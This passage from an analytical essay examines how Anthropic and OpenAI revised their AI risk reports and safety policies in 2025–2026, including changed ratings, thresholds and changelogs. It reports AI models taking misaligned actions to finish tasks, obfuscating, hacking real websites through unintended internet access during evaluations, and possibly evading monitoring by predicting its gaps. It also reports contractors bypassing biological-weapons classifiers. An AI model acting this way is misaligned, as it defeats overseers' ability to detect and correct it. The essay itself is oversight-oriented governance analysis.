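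The claim about goals now comes in several parts. In 2025 Anthropic thought Opus 4 unlikely to have dangerous goals that were stable across conversations, though it allowed for clearly misaligned actions in rare, isolated contexts. In Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview, the company called the model its best-aligned release, but reported that it sometimes took misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks and that earlier versions had, in rare cases, actively obfuscated. The August report separates known misalignment from two unknown kinds, one that appears across a broad range of inputs and one that appears only in particular contexts. The total is a sum over the three:

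$$R = \sum_{i} P_i \times H_i \times U_i$$

Here *P* is the probability that this kind of misalignment occurs, *H* is the expected harm if it does, and *U* is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. For known misalignment, *P* is high because Anthropic has seen examples, so the argument depends on low *H* and *U*. For the broad unknown kind, it depends mostly on a very low *P*, since Anthropic thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to help against something it has failed to detect. Anthropic says it is less confident about the context-dependent kind. It doesn't give numbers for any of these factors, and thezvi doubts that the formula is much use. But the formula does help show which part of the argument a change affects. For example, if Anthropic discovers a gap in its monitoring, *U* goes up even if the models are unchanged.

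Anthropic was most explicit about the argument from similarity. In February it reasoned that Opus 4.6 was close to Opus 4.5 in training and capability, and that wide use of Opus 4.5 had produced no warning signs of dangerous goals. It added that this reasoning would fail for a model much more capable than its predecessor. Mythos Preview was such a model, and in April Anthropic wrote that it gave the argument less weight than before because the jump in capability was larger than between previous releases. That passage clearly discloses a changed assumption, since it includes the old position, the new one and the reason for the change. In August Anthropic used the argument again as one of several supports for the claim that broad misalignment is very unlikely.

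As its models became more capable, Anthropic came to rely more on monitoring. In August it argued that a misaligned model would probably have to try something harmful many times, that many of the attempts would happen where Anthropic was monitoring, and that it would catch at least one. For example, if Anthropic had a one-in-eight chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, its chance of catching at least one of ten would be 1 − (7/8)¹⁰, or about 74%. But a model that needed only one attempt would go undetected seven times in eight, and a model that knew where the gaps in the monitoring were could evade detection more often. According to thezvi, Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware model could predict some of these gaps. Anthropic's second-stage filter, which cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, also discarded most of the genuine cases in two of its tests.

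Three days after publishing the April update, Anthropic corrected its account of this monitoring. It added a changelog with an entry to "clarify" that its red-teaming had covered one key component of a monitoring system rather than the full system. The entry is dated and easy to find, unlike those for many revisions. The change is material because a reader of the first version could reasonably have thought the evidence for the monitoring was stronger than it was.

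The scope of the rating changed as well. In February the sabotage category included "innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations. The April update excludes "honest mistakes", but its description of the threat does not mention that this is new. Anthropic also changed its list of pathways, the routes by which a model might cause a catastrophe. The pilot had nine, including leaks of proprietary information, which Anthropic considered the hardest to rule out but also the furthest from direct catastrophe. The February report had eight, and leaks no longer had their own section. April's update had six, because Anthropic set aside external uses of a model that it had not released generally, and in August there were eight again. The April rating was higher than February's, so if honest mistakes and external uses add any risk, the like-for-like increase was larger than the two labels suggest.

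### Why the misalignment rating rose

Anthropic attributed the August increase to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) also reported. Some of the incidents occurred in Anthropic's own evaluations. According to thezvi, models in these evaluations had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three cases, and Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

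Yet Anthropic also wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", and that it had chosen "low" because its uncertainty had grown. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) concludes that the change reflects uncertainty and not new evidence. But overlooking models with open internet access is itself new evidence about how well Anthropic notices problems, and the August argument depends on Anthropic noticing them.

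The argument also has an internal problem, which thezvi points out. Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment (misalignment that somebody causes on purpose) as "low". The overall risk includes this one, so it could not have been "very low" whatever the rest of the analysis showed. Anthropic may have used "low" loosely when rating engineered misalignment.

The decision seems to have been close. Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, had it review the draft, and published the review. According to that review, senior staff argued both for and against raising the rating. The review also criticizes one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports", because a mechanism for keeping certain material out of training had failed repeatedly and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Training on a test may improve a model's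 score without improving what the test is meant to measure. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that with more time it would have been worth addressing this one in more detail. A 24-minute review by the developer's own model is a poor substitute for an outside one, but it did disclose a disagreement that readers could not have seen from the rating alone.

### METR's reviews of the sabotage reports

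METR has externally reviewed several of these documents. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the report on Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly but that more analysis would improve the report in places.

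Anthropic then revised the Opus 4.6 report, and METR also reviewed the new draft, dated 3 March. METR (2026) published both reviews with an appendix on how they differ. At that point, the public could not yet read the text covered by the second review, though METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match it. METR promised a further review if the final wording changed in any way that affected its opinion. This is a useful safeguard against silent changes because it makes someone other than the developer responsible for noticing them.

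METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its assessment window closed on 16 March, before Anthropic published the Mythos Preview update. A METR staff member later tested the internal monitoring described in the August report and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic commented, as quoted by thezvi, that none was "as severe as the ones we were already aware of", which implies that it already knew of more severe ones. After the report came out, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that the company had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents. That should reduce the gaps in coverage, but not necessarily the number of genuine cases that the filter discards.

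Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the company's management, to request an external review of a risk report. The trust had not requested one for the August report when it came out.

### The classifier gap

The second change in August corrected a factual assumption. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are separate AI models that check requests and answers in real time and block help with biological weapons. The table of findings in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) lists these classifiers and "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions" among the safeguards for the company's stronger models. The rating of "very low but not negligible" therefore relied on the assumption that Anthropic had already vetted anyone who could use these models without the classifiers.

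The assumption was false when Anthropic published the report. The Next Web gives the fullest account. Anthropic pays contractors, through outside vendors, to converse with its models and judge the answers. The blocking classifiers did not run on any of this traffic from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers the classifiers were meant to block. Anthropic wrote that someone with bad intentions could probably have gotten a red-teaming role.

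The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so none of this traffic reached any review process. A developer can't find such a gap by watching its usual alerts, because an absence of alerts can also mean that nothing happened.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human message from the period and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming exercises, and 62 from neither. Staff read all 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

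This evidence is fairly reassuring about what happened, but its strength depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag, and The Next Web doesn't report that figure. It is weaker evidence about the risk in February, because a risk can exist without causing harm.

Anthropic seems to have reasoned in a similar way. It wrote that it had not considered its human feedback platforms as a source of risk in the February report, and that the discovery made other, similar problems more likely. It then raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low". This change is a restatement because the models, tests and thresholds were the same as in February, and only Anthropic's knowledge of its own systems had changed.

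This is one of the best disclosures in the series because Anthropic identified the old and new ratings, the false assumption and the dates. But the correction is in section 4.6.1 of a 186-page report, and ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) fairly calls it "quiet". The Next Web notes that most coverage led with the misalignment rating instead.

Nobody noticed the faulty flag for eleven months, which is a reason to doubt any safeguard that Anthropic assumes is running, including safeguards outside biology such as the monitoring in its misalignment argument. An earlier incident involved the same platforms. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. For about two weeks, they could access models including Mythos Preview without its blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the breach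 within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had taken model weights or customer data.

### Automated research and tests that stop measuring

The third category is the risk that AI will automate research and development, especially in AI, and speed up progress beyond what people can manage. In February Anthropic rated this risk "very low", reasoning that Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate the work fully. Its report has 45 pages on sabotage and five on automated research. Earlier that month, Anthropic had acknowledged that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for this capability was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than the company would like.

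METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report does not adequately support its conclusion. METR later published an updated version of the review, which it expected to cover changes Anthropic was making to the report, and the finding remains in that version. The conclusion could still be true, but the rating was the most confident of the four in February's table, the only "very low" without a qualification, and it had some of the thinnest support.

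By August the evidence had become harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that Claude was writing a large majority of the code merged into its production systems, and that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Its most concrete tests had also saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the maximum for further improvement to show. A low score on a test of research skills is evidence that a model can't do the job, but a score near the maximum shows only that the model is at least as good as the test can measure, not how much better it might be. Saturation therefore removes evidence that the risk is low without adding evidence that it is high. Anthropic said it was less confident, which is the proper response. According to a report on Webull, it still rated the risk "low" because its models did not meet the threshold for additional safeguards,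 which it had reworded in July.

CoBench, one of Anthropic's newer tests that are not yet saturated, measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. According to thezvi, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Comparing scores with that figure is more specific than saying that the model is far from automating research, and it partly provides the kind of support that METR found lacking. But the 85% figure is Anthropic's own judgement. Anthropic also removed the problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably, so the scores understate how much of the original set the models can handle. And Mythos 5 scored below its predecessor, which suggests either noise or that CoBench measures something narrower than research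 ability.

It is also unclear whether the rating for automated research changed. February's table rated the risk "very low", and METR reviewed that claim, but the blog ai.rud.is describes the rating as staying at "low", with less conviction. The February report may have caused the confusion. Just below the table, Anthropic wrote that risks were "low for each of our priority threat models", although it had rated three of the four "very low". The rating for automated research may have gone up a step without commentators noticing. Or Anthropic may use the two terms almost interchangeably, in which case the widely reported rise in the misalignment rating means less than the headlines implied.

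### How much a verbal rating can show

Anthropic used words rather than numbers because, as it said in the pilot, it did not understand the pathways well enough to agree on a precise probability. A number that nobody believed would not have improved the estimate. Words can still show whether risk has risen or fallen. Readers learned from "very low, but higher than for previous models" that Anthropic thought the risk had grown, even though the main label was the same.

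The labels "very low" and "low" can't show how much the risk grew. As thezvi notes, there doesn't seem to be a strict definition that separates them. Suppose "very low" meant a probability below 1 in 1,000 and "low" meant 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. An increase from 0.01 to 0.9 in 1,000 would then multiply the risk by 90 without changing the label, while an increase from 0.9 to 1.1 in 1,000 would change the label but hardly change the risk. So the April increase, which stayed within "very low", could have been larger than the August increase that made the news.

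The labels also mix the size of a risk with uncertainty about it. In February, Anthropic stated the two separately for novel weapons, which it rated "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". In August, it raised the misalignment rating because of uncertainty, though it said the underlying argument probably still supported "very low". Under February's convention, Anthropic might have rated misalignment "very low, but with substantial uncertainty" in August and reported no increase.

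Anthropic could be more informative without committing itself to a probability. It already used a ratio in February, when it described the sabotage it worried about as the kind that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by, for example, 50% or more. It could compare its own ratings similarly, saying whether it thinks the risk is a tenth or several times higher than in the last report, and how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from what it has learned about its safeguards.

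## How Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic judges its models against the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a change in the policy's wording can affect a risk rating even if the model stays the same. The company published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. The latest on its policy page, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. On that page, Anthropic describes several of its revisions as minor or as clarifications.

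Readers can check such a description by asking whether the same facts could require something different from Anthropic under the new wording. If they could, the change is substantive, however few words changed. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic also promised to "record any differences from the prior draft in a change log", and later versions contain a similar promise.

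### From pausing to reducing interim risk

Version 1.0 introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), tiers of safeguards that get stricter as models become more capable. Zhu reproduces its central commitment, that Anthropic would pause scaling, delay deployment, or both if its ability to scale up its models outran its ability to comply with the safety procedures for their level. Under Version 2.0, from October 2024, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic couldn't put in place immediately, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels".

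Under version 1.0, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards and the ones against misuse weren't ready, Anthropic had to stop scaling or hold the model back. Under the newer wording, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could instead approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Version 2.2's examples are blocking some responses and switching to a weaker model for a particular subject. The public is no worse off if the interim measures are as good as the required safeguards, but the two executives decide whether they are, and they only have to share their plan with the board.

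Zhu found no mention of this change in the eleven-item changelog and uses it as a leading example of a silent weakening. Anthropic had opened the changelog by saying it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. But Zhu's printed comparison leaves out a narrower commitment to pause training, which was in the policy by version 2.2. Anthropic would stop training any model at least as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security until that security was in place. It would also withdraw a model, or delete its weights, if interim measures could not reduce the risk enough. So Anthropic still had a firm commitment to pause training, but that commitment no longer depended on the safeguards against misuse.

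Anthropic was more open about other requirements that it loosened in 2024. It listed several ways it had fallen short of version 1.0, including a round of evaluations finished three days after a three-month deadline. The new policy extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. Anthropic also clearly disclosed a changed assumption when it stopped treating a model's ability to survive and copy itself autonomously as a trigger for ASL-3. It explained that it no longer believed this ability, at the level it had first considered, would require ASL-3 safeguards.

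The same changelog also describes a substantive change as a clarification. Under a heading about clarified threat models, Anthropic removed its commitment to protect ASL-2 models against distillation attacks, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers. The paragraph discloses the removal, but someone reading only the headings would miss it. Anthropic has also used the word for stricter requirements. Its page describes version 2.1, from March 2025, as "minor updates clarifying" which thresholds would require stronger safeguards, but *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) adds a new threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes.

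### Insiders and the ASL-3 security standard

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, and Anthropic called it a minor revision that amended a footnote. The footnote specifies which Anthropic employees the ASL-3 security standard must stop from stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The standard had previously covered all employees except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

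The footnote defines a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill, as anyone who has persistent access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them. The standard therefore stopped covering the employees best placed to steal a model. This change is substantive because a security system that could stop everyone except those employees would have failed the old standard but passes the new one.

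Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. Its main worry about weapons was that many people would gain access to an unguarded model, which it thought more likely through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It also thought that the few employees capable of theft did not significantly affect the risk. Because the changelog states this assumption, readers can dispute it. Theft is less likely when few people are capable of it, but one thief who published the weights could give an unguarded model to anyone with the hardware to run it.

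Version 2.2 describes all of Anthropic's current models as needing only ASL-2 safeguards, and the company first deployed models with ASL-3 safeguards that same month. Anthropic therefore narrowed the ASL-3 standard at most 17 days before it first applied. The company may have been checking the details before using them, or it may have lowered a requirement that it could not have met in time. The changelog doesn't settle which explanation is right, and a redline can't, because it shows only how the text changed.

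### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) was a complete rewrite. Anthropic announced the most important change at length. It separated what it would do regardless of its competitors' actions from what it recommended for the whole industry. It said it could not commit to following the industry recommendations alone. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

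A footnote in version 2.2 had already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. That footnote released Anthropic from its commitment only if a competitor acted this way, whereas version 3.0 made the commitment itself conditional.

Anthropic still commits to delay in two scenarios. In the first, it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and Anthropic will delay until it matches their efforts to reduce risk. Neither commitment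 applies if a single careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either scenario applies.

Anthropic dropped its fourfold effective-compute trigger without announcing the change. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms, so a fourfold increase is a performance gain equivalent to training with four times the computing power. Version 2.2 required a comprehensive assessment when a model reached four times the effective compute of the last model given one, or after six months of improvements such as fine-tuning. Version 3.0 instead requires a risk report every three to six months. If Anthropic releases a "significantly more capable" model between reports, it must also publicly discuss how that model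 affects the analysis.

Zhu counts this as partially announced because Anthropic gave the new schedule but did not mention that it had removed the old trigger. The difference could matter if a model reached five times the effective compute two months after the last assessment. Version 2.2 required a full assessment in that case, ideally within about a month. Under version 3.0, what Anthropic has to publish before its next report depends on whether it deploys the model and how capable it judges the model to be. Anthropic had a reasonable case for the change, since it had said in version 2.2 that measuring effective compute was an open research question and that it might adopt another metric. But it replaced the metric with a judgement, and readers would not have known from the announcement that the policy had previously used a numerical threshold.

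Zhu also found no mention that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The list in version 2.2 had one entry, cyber operations, and the table of thresholds in version 3.0 has no row for cyber-attacks.

Version 3.0 also changed the research thresholds. In Version 2.2, the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one was the ability to accelerate AI progress dramatically. Version 3.0 kept only a form of the higher one, two weeks after Anthropic had acknowledged that the lower one was becoming difficult to rule out. It kept part of what AI R&D-4 required, an argument about the risks from misaligned models, in a new row on sabotage, but Anthropic no longer had to determine whether a model had reached the lower threshold.

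None of this appears in the policy's changelog. The entry for version 3.0 describes it as a comprehensive rewrite and links to the announcement, which falls well short of recording "any differences".

### Two minor updates or five material changes

On its policy page, Anthropic described version 3.1, from April 2026, as "two minor updates" that did not significantly change the substance, along with smaller edits for style and clarity. One update defined the threshold for automated research more clearly. The other stated that Anthropic remained free to pause development even when the policy did not require it. Zhu found five material changes in the same revision, of which four weakened a commitment and one was an addition.

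The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) is closer to Zhu's account than the company's web page is, and less reassuring. It lists three changes, while the web page lists two; the third is to how the company uses internal feedback on risk reports. The changelog calls the changes mostly clarifications, but says that the new definition involves "some substantive changes".

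The redline marks 15 passages. Zhu treats six as editorial and groups the other nine into the five material changes. Anthropic's web page and changelog together fully identify three of the five.

The remaining two changes show what readers could miss. Under version 3.0, "separate internal reviewers" would give comprehensive feedback on each draft risk report. Under the current text, Anthropic will "solicit comprehensive internal feedback" and may use it to improve the report. The reviewers no longer have to be separate, so people who helped write a report could also review it. The changelog mentions only how Anthropic uses the feedback, not this loss of independence.

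The other change affects which unreleased models a risk report must cover. Version 3.0 included those that could pose significant risks beyond those of Anthropic's public models. The current text instead compares them with models covered by an earlier risk report. Suppose Anthropic has two equally dangerous unreleased models, both more dangerous than anything it has released, and has already reported on the first. Version 3.0 required the next report to cover the second, but the current text may not. The change is defensible because a second analysis might add little, but neither of Anthropic's prose accounts mentioned it.

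Later revisions were not all in one direction. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve external reviewers. Version 3.3, from May 2026, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", a description that gives no direction. The texts show two opposite movements:

- **The weapon.** It previously had to be capable of damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, and now damage comparable to COVID-19 is enough. This makes the threshold easier to reach.
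- **The model's help.** The model previously had to help an expert-backed team significantly. It now has to substitute for one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit. This makes the threshold harder to reach.

A model that halved an expert team's work on an extremely destructive weapon could therefore have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. A model that could replace the specialist, but only for a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19, would cross the new threshold but not the old one.

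### The threshold for automated research

The definition that Anthropic said it clarified in version 3.1 has had four forms since May 2025. Anthropic's log lists no changes to it in versions 3.2 or 3.3.

| Version | When Anthropic considers the threshold met | Rate used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (AI R&D-5) | One year brings two years' worth of progress | Average from early 2018 to early 2024 |
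| 3.0 | A model could compress two years of progress into one | Progress from 2018 to 2024 |
| 3.1 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, in a way that "could lead" to more acceleration | The rate expected without significant contributions from AI |
| 3.4 | As in 3.1, but more acceleration must seem "likely" | Both the rate in 3.1 and the fastest sustained rate observed without significant contributions from AI |

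In version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year. Because this growth compounds, two years' progress in one year meant a 35 × 35 increase, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000-fold.

The effect of the July revision is easiest to see in symbols. Let *r* be the actual or expected rate of progress, *c* the rate that Anthropic would expect without AI's contributions, and *h* the fastest rate sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed significantly. The test for doubling changed as follows:

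$$\text{3.1: } r \geq 2c \qquad\qquad \text{3.4: } r \geq 2\max(c, h)$$

The July test made the threshold harder to reach, because some rates that pass the April test fail the July one, while any rate that passes the July test also passes the April one. The alternative route, in which models could replace the whole research staff, stayed the same.

For example, suppose AI progress was 10 points a year on some index before AI tools made much difference, and is still 10 now. Without the tools, it would have fallen to 5 because new ideas have become harder to find. Under the April wording, this meets the doubling test, since 10 is twice 5, and Anthropic could reasonably conclude that the threshold is met too. Under the July wording, progress would have to reach 20, so the same evidence would fall short.

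Anthropic disclosed this change well, explaining in the changelog for version 3.4 what changed, in which direction and why. It described almost exactly this case, in which progress is constant or slowing but much faster than it would be without AI, and said that it would not consider the threshold crossed. The threshold, it explained, is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Anthropic also admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

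The reasoning is convincing if runaway acceleration is the only danger. But in its recommendations for this threshold, Anthropic also warns that AI systems might by then be doing much of the research behind its risk assessments, so people would have to treat the evidence as suspect. In the example, AI already accounts for half of all progress, so that concern would be pressing even though the pace is steady.

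The April change is harder to classify. The new route through replacing the research staff made the threshold easier to reach, and the condition about automation made it harder. Anthropic also replaced the historical comparison rate with a hypothetical one, which is not a clarification and could make the threshold easier or harder to reach. If the average rate from 2018 to 2024 was 8 in the example, version 3.0 required 16, whereas version 3.1 required 10. Anthropic did clarify the threshold by ruling out a reading under which doubling researchers' productivity would have been enough.

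Three other commitments depend on this definition. A model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable", and Anthropic uses that term to decide when its two conditional commitments to delay apply. It also guarantees an external review only for a significantly redacted risk report that covers such a model. Anthropic may have postponed all three commitments by raising the threshold in July, but it did not point this out in the changelog.

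The August risk report would probably have reached the same result under the April wording. Anthropic says AI had not yet made its research twice as fast, and it doesn't expect a given increase in research productivity to produce an equal increase in progress. The change in wording will matter more for later models.

### The compliance framework

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document for legal requirements, has its own version of the automated-research threshold. Zhu reproduces the framework's changelog, which lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. According to the entry for version 1.2, dated 8 June, Anthropic revised the threshold to better reflect the threat model and "clarify how the threshold is operationalized". In version 2, dated 24 July, it revised the threshold again to match version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

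Zhu could not obtain the first three versions because Anthropic had withdrawn them from the portal that hosts the framework. Readers can therefore see what Anthropic says it changed in June but can't compare the old wording with the new. The closest guide to the June change is the April revision of the main policy, which Anthropic described in its changelog as partly substantive. If the June revision made the same change, "clarify" does not adequately describe it. For the July revision, readers do have the explanation in the changelog for version 3.4.

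The missing versions also make it harder to trace commitments that Anthropic moved out of the main policy. Version 2.2 included plans for security audits, with independent testing by renowned experts. Zhu traces these plans to a more general passage in the compliance framework about regular testing and independent review, and finds that Anthropic's account of version 3.0 does not connect the two. A reader looking for the audit commitments in February 2026 would have needed a version of the compliance framework that is no longer available.

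### The argument over version 3.0

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has defended its revisions, arguing that people should judge them on their merits. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, has argued that candour is better than commitments a company will not keep. Both arguments have some force. If Anthropic would not have paused alone, its promise to do so could have misled governments deciding whether to regulate. Anthropic also withdrew the promise before the situation it feared arose, and gave its reasons publicly.

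Critics answer that a commitment is most useful when keeping it becomes difficult. If a company can drop a promise whenever it changes its mind, the promise is only a prediction of what the company will want to do later. Gallagher therefore treats changing the rules as a way of escaping them. Anthropic seems to recognise the problem. It says in its policy that it will try not to make the goals in its safety roadmap less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". It has no such rule for revising the policy itself, although the timing of the insider exclusion and the removal of AI R&D-4 both raise the question of whether Anthropic relaxed requirements because it could not meet them.

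Karnofsky's test also depends on readers knowing what changed. Anthropic announced and explained the removal of the unilateral pause, so readers could judge it, but they had to compare the texts to find the loss of the fourfold trigger or of separate internal reviewers before they could judge either.

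## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its changing cyber risk rating

OpenAI has published two versions of its framework, compared with nine versions of Anthropic's policy. *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) came out in December 2023, and version 2, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), replaced it on 15 April 2025. Since then OpenAI has changed a good deal about how it tests and contains its models, but it has announced most of those changes in blog posts and has not revised the framework's text.

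Version 2 tracks three capability areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Each has two thresholds. A model is "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by existing routes, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before release. A model is "Critical" if it could create an unprecedented kind of threat, and OpenAI then needs safeguards during development too. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate decides.

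### The changelog of April 2025

OpenAI introduced its twelve-item changelog as a list of "key changes" and did not claim that it was complete. Four items begin with "clarify", but others are more candid. OpenAI wrote that it was deprioritising safety drills, that it would handle persuasion outside the framework, and that it was dropping the ratings "low" and "medium" because they had played no practical role. It also called its old way of checking safeguards "flawed". It had been re-running the capability tests with the safeguards on, and it now planned to assess each safeguard separately. Readers learn from that entry that the method changed and why they should trust the old results less.

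OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), described a sharper focus, stronger requirements and clearer guidance. But Zhu found that the revision weakened the framework in far more places than it strengthened it, and only nine of the Beta's 41 commitments remained materially unchanged. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* gives the announcement some support, praising the new version's more sensible structure and its coverage of the risk from misaligned models that OpenAI uses internally. But it calls the framework a weak commitment because the sections on safeguards rarely specify how sure OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi warned readers not to rely on the changelog because it was incomplete.

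### One change in the changelog and two missing from it

Version 2 allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that adjusting would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

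Item 11 of the changelog describes this as an approach for "maintaining responsible safeguards" if another company releases such a system. Someone who read only that item might not realise that the safeguards could get weaker. Zhu, who counts announcement posts as well as changelogs, codes the change as announced.

The duty to acknowledge an adjustment is valuable because it commits OpenAI in advance to disclosing a lowered requirement. But whenever the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, and OpenAI did not commit to disclosing that step. A rival's release could therefore lead the group to accept weaker safeguards without a formal adjustment that OpenAI would have to acknowledge.

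The formal route may be hard to use in practice. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented its 2026 training pause as a decision it had to make without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. A company in that position can't easily confirm that a rival's safeguards are worse.

The changelog omits footnote 6, which covers derived models. OpenAI often makes these by distilling an existing model into a smaller one, fine-tuning it on extra data, or quantising it (storing its weights less precisely to save memory). Under the footnote, derived models "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" if OpenAI has determined that the original model is below the High threshold, unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly.

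This assumption is sensible for quantising, which rarely makes a model more capable, but less safe for fine-tuning. Suppose OpenAI rates a model just below High in cybersecurity and then fine-tunes it on thousands of solved security problems. The framework's general rule, which covers any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, should apply in a case this obvious. In less obvious cases, OpenAI would need a reason to suspect an increase before it ran the tests that normally reveal one. The footnote also fits poorly with OpenAI's description, elsewhere in version 2, of any single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. If so, a model's result below the threshold is weak grounds for exempting other models derived from that model.

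The other omission is the weakened commitment on outside access, one of Zhu's examples of a silent change. In the Beta, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". In version 2, it will work with third parties to evaluate a model only if it decides that the deployment warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". That clause does not mention governments. Version 2 therefore allows OpenAI to refuse all outside testing of a model because it sees no need for it, which would have broken the Beta commitment.

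OpenAI has done more than its minimum commitment requires. When its Astra model approached the Critical threshold in August 2026, OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and AI safety organisations to test the model. The weaker wording matters more for a release that OpenAI considers routine, because outsiders then have no promise to cite.

### From High to Critical

OpenAI's cybersecurity rating rose twice in 2026 after the company first treated a model as High, but the thresholds did not change. In August and September, OpenAI restated the Critical threshold in almost exactly the words of April 2025. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

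| Date | Rating | OpenAI's stated reason | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High | Precaution | New model, and a cautious rule for uncertain results |
| 7 August 2026 | Critical "cannot" be ruled out for Astra | Internal evaluations over the previous few days, and expert assessments | New model and new evidence |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra rated Critical | More evidence and additional evaluations | New evidence about the same model |

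The February step is the hardest to classify. Version 2 gives three examples of what the Safety Advisory Group might do with test results: find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for more research. Treating a model as over the threshold while still unsure isn't among them. In May 2026, OpenAI described this practice in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about its legal obligations. As a precaution, the company had treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

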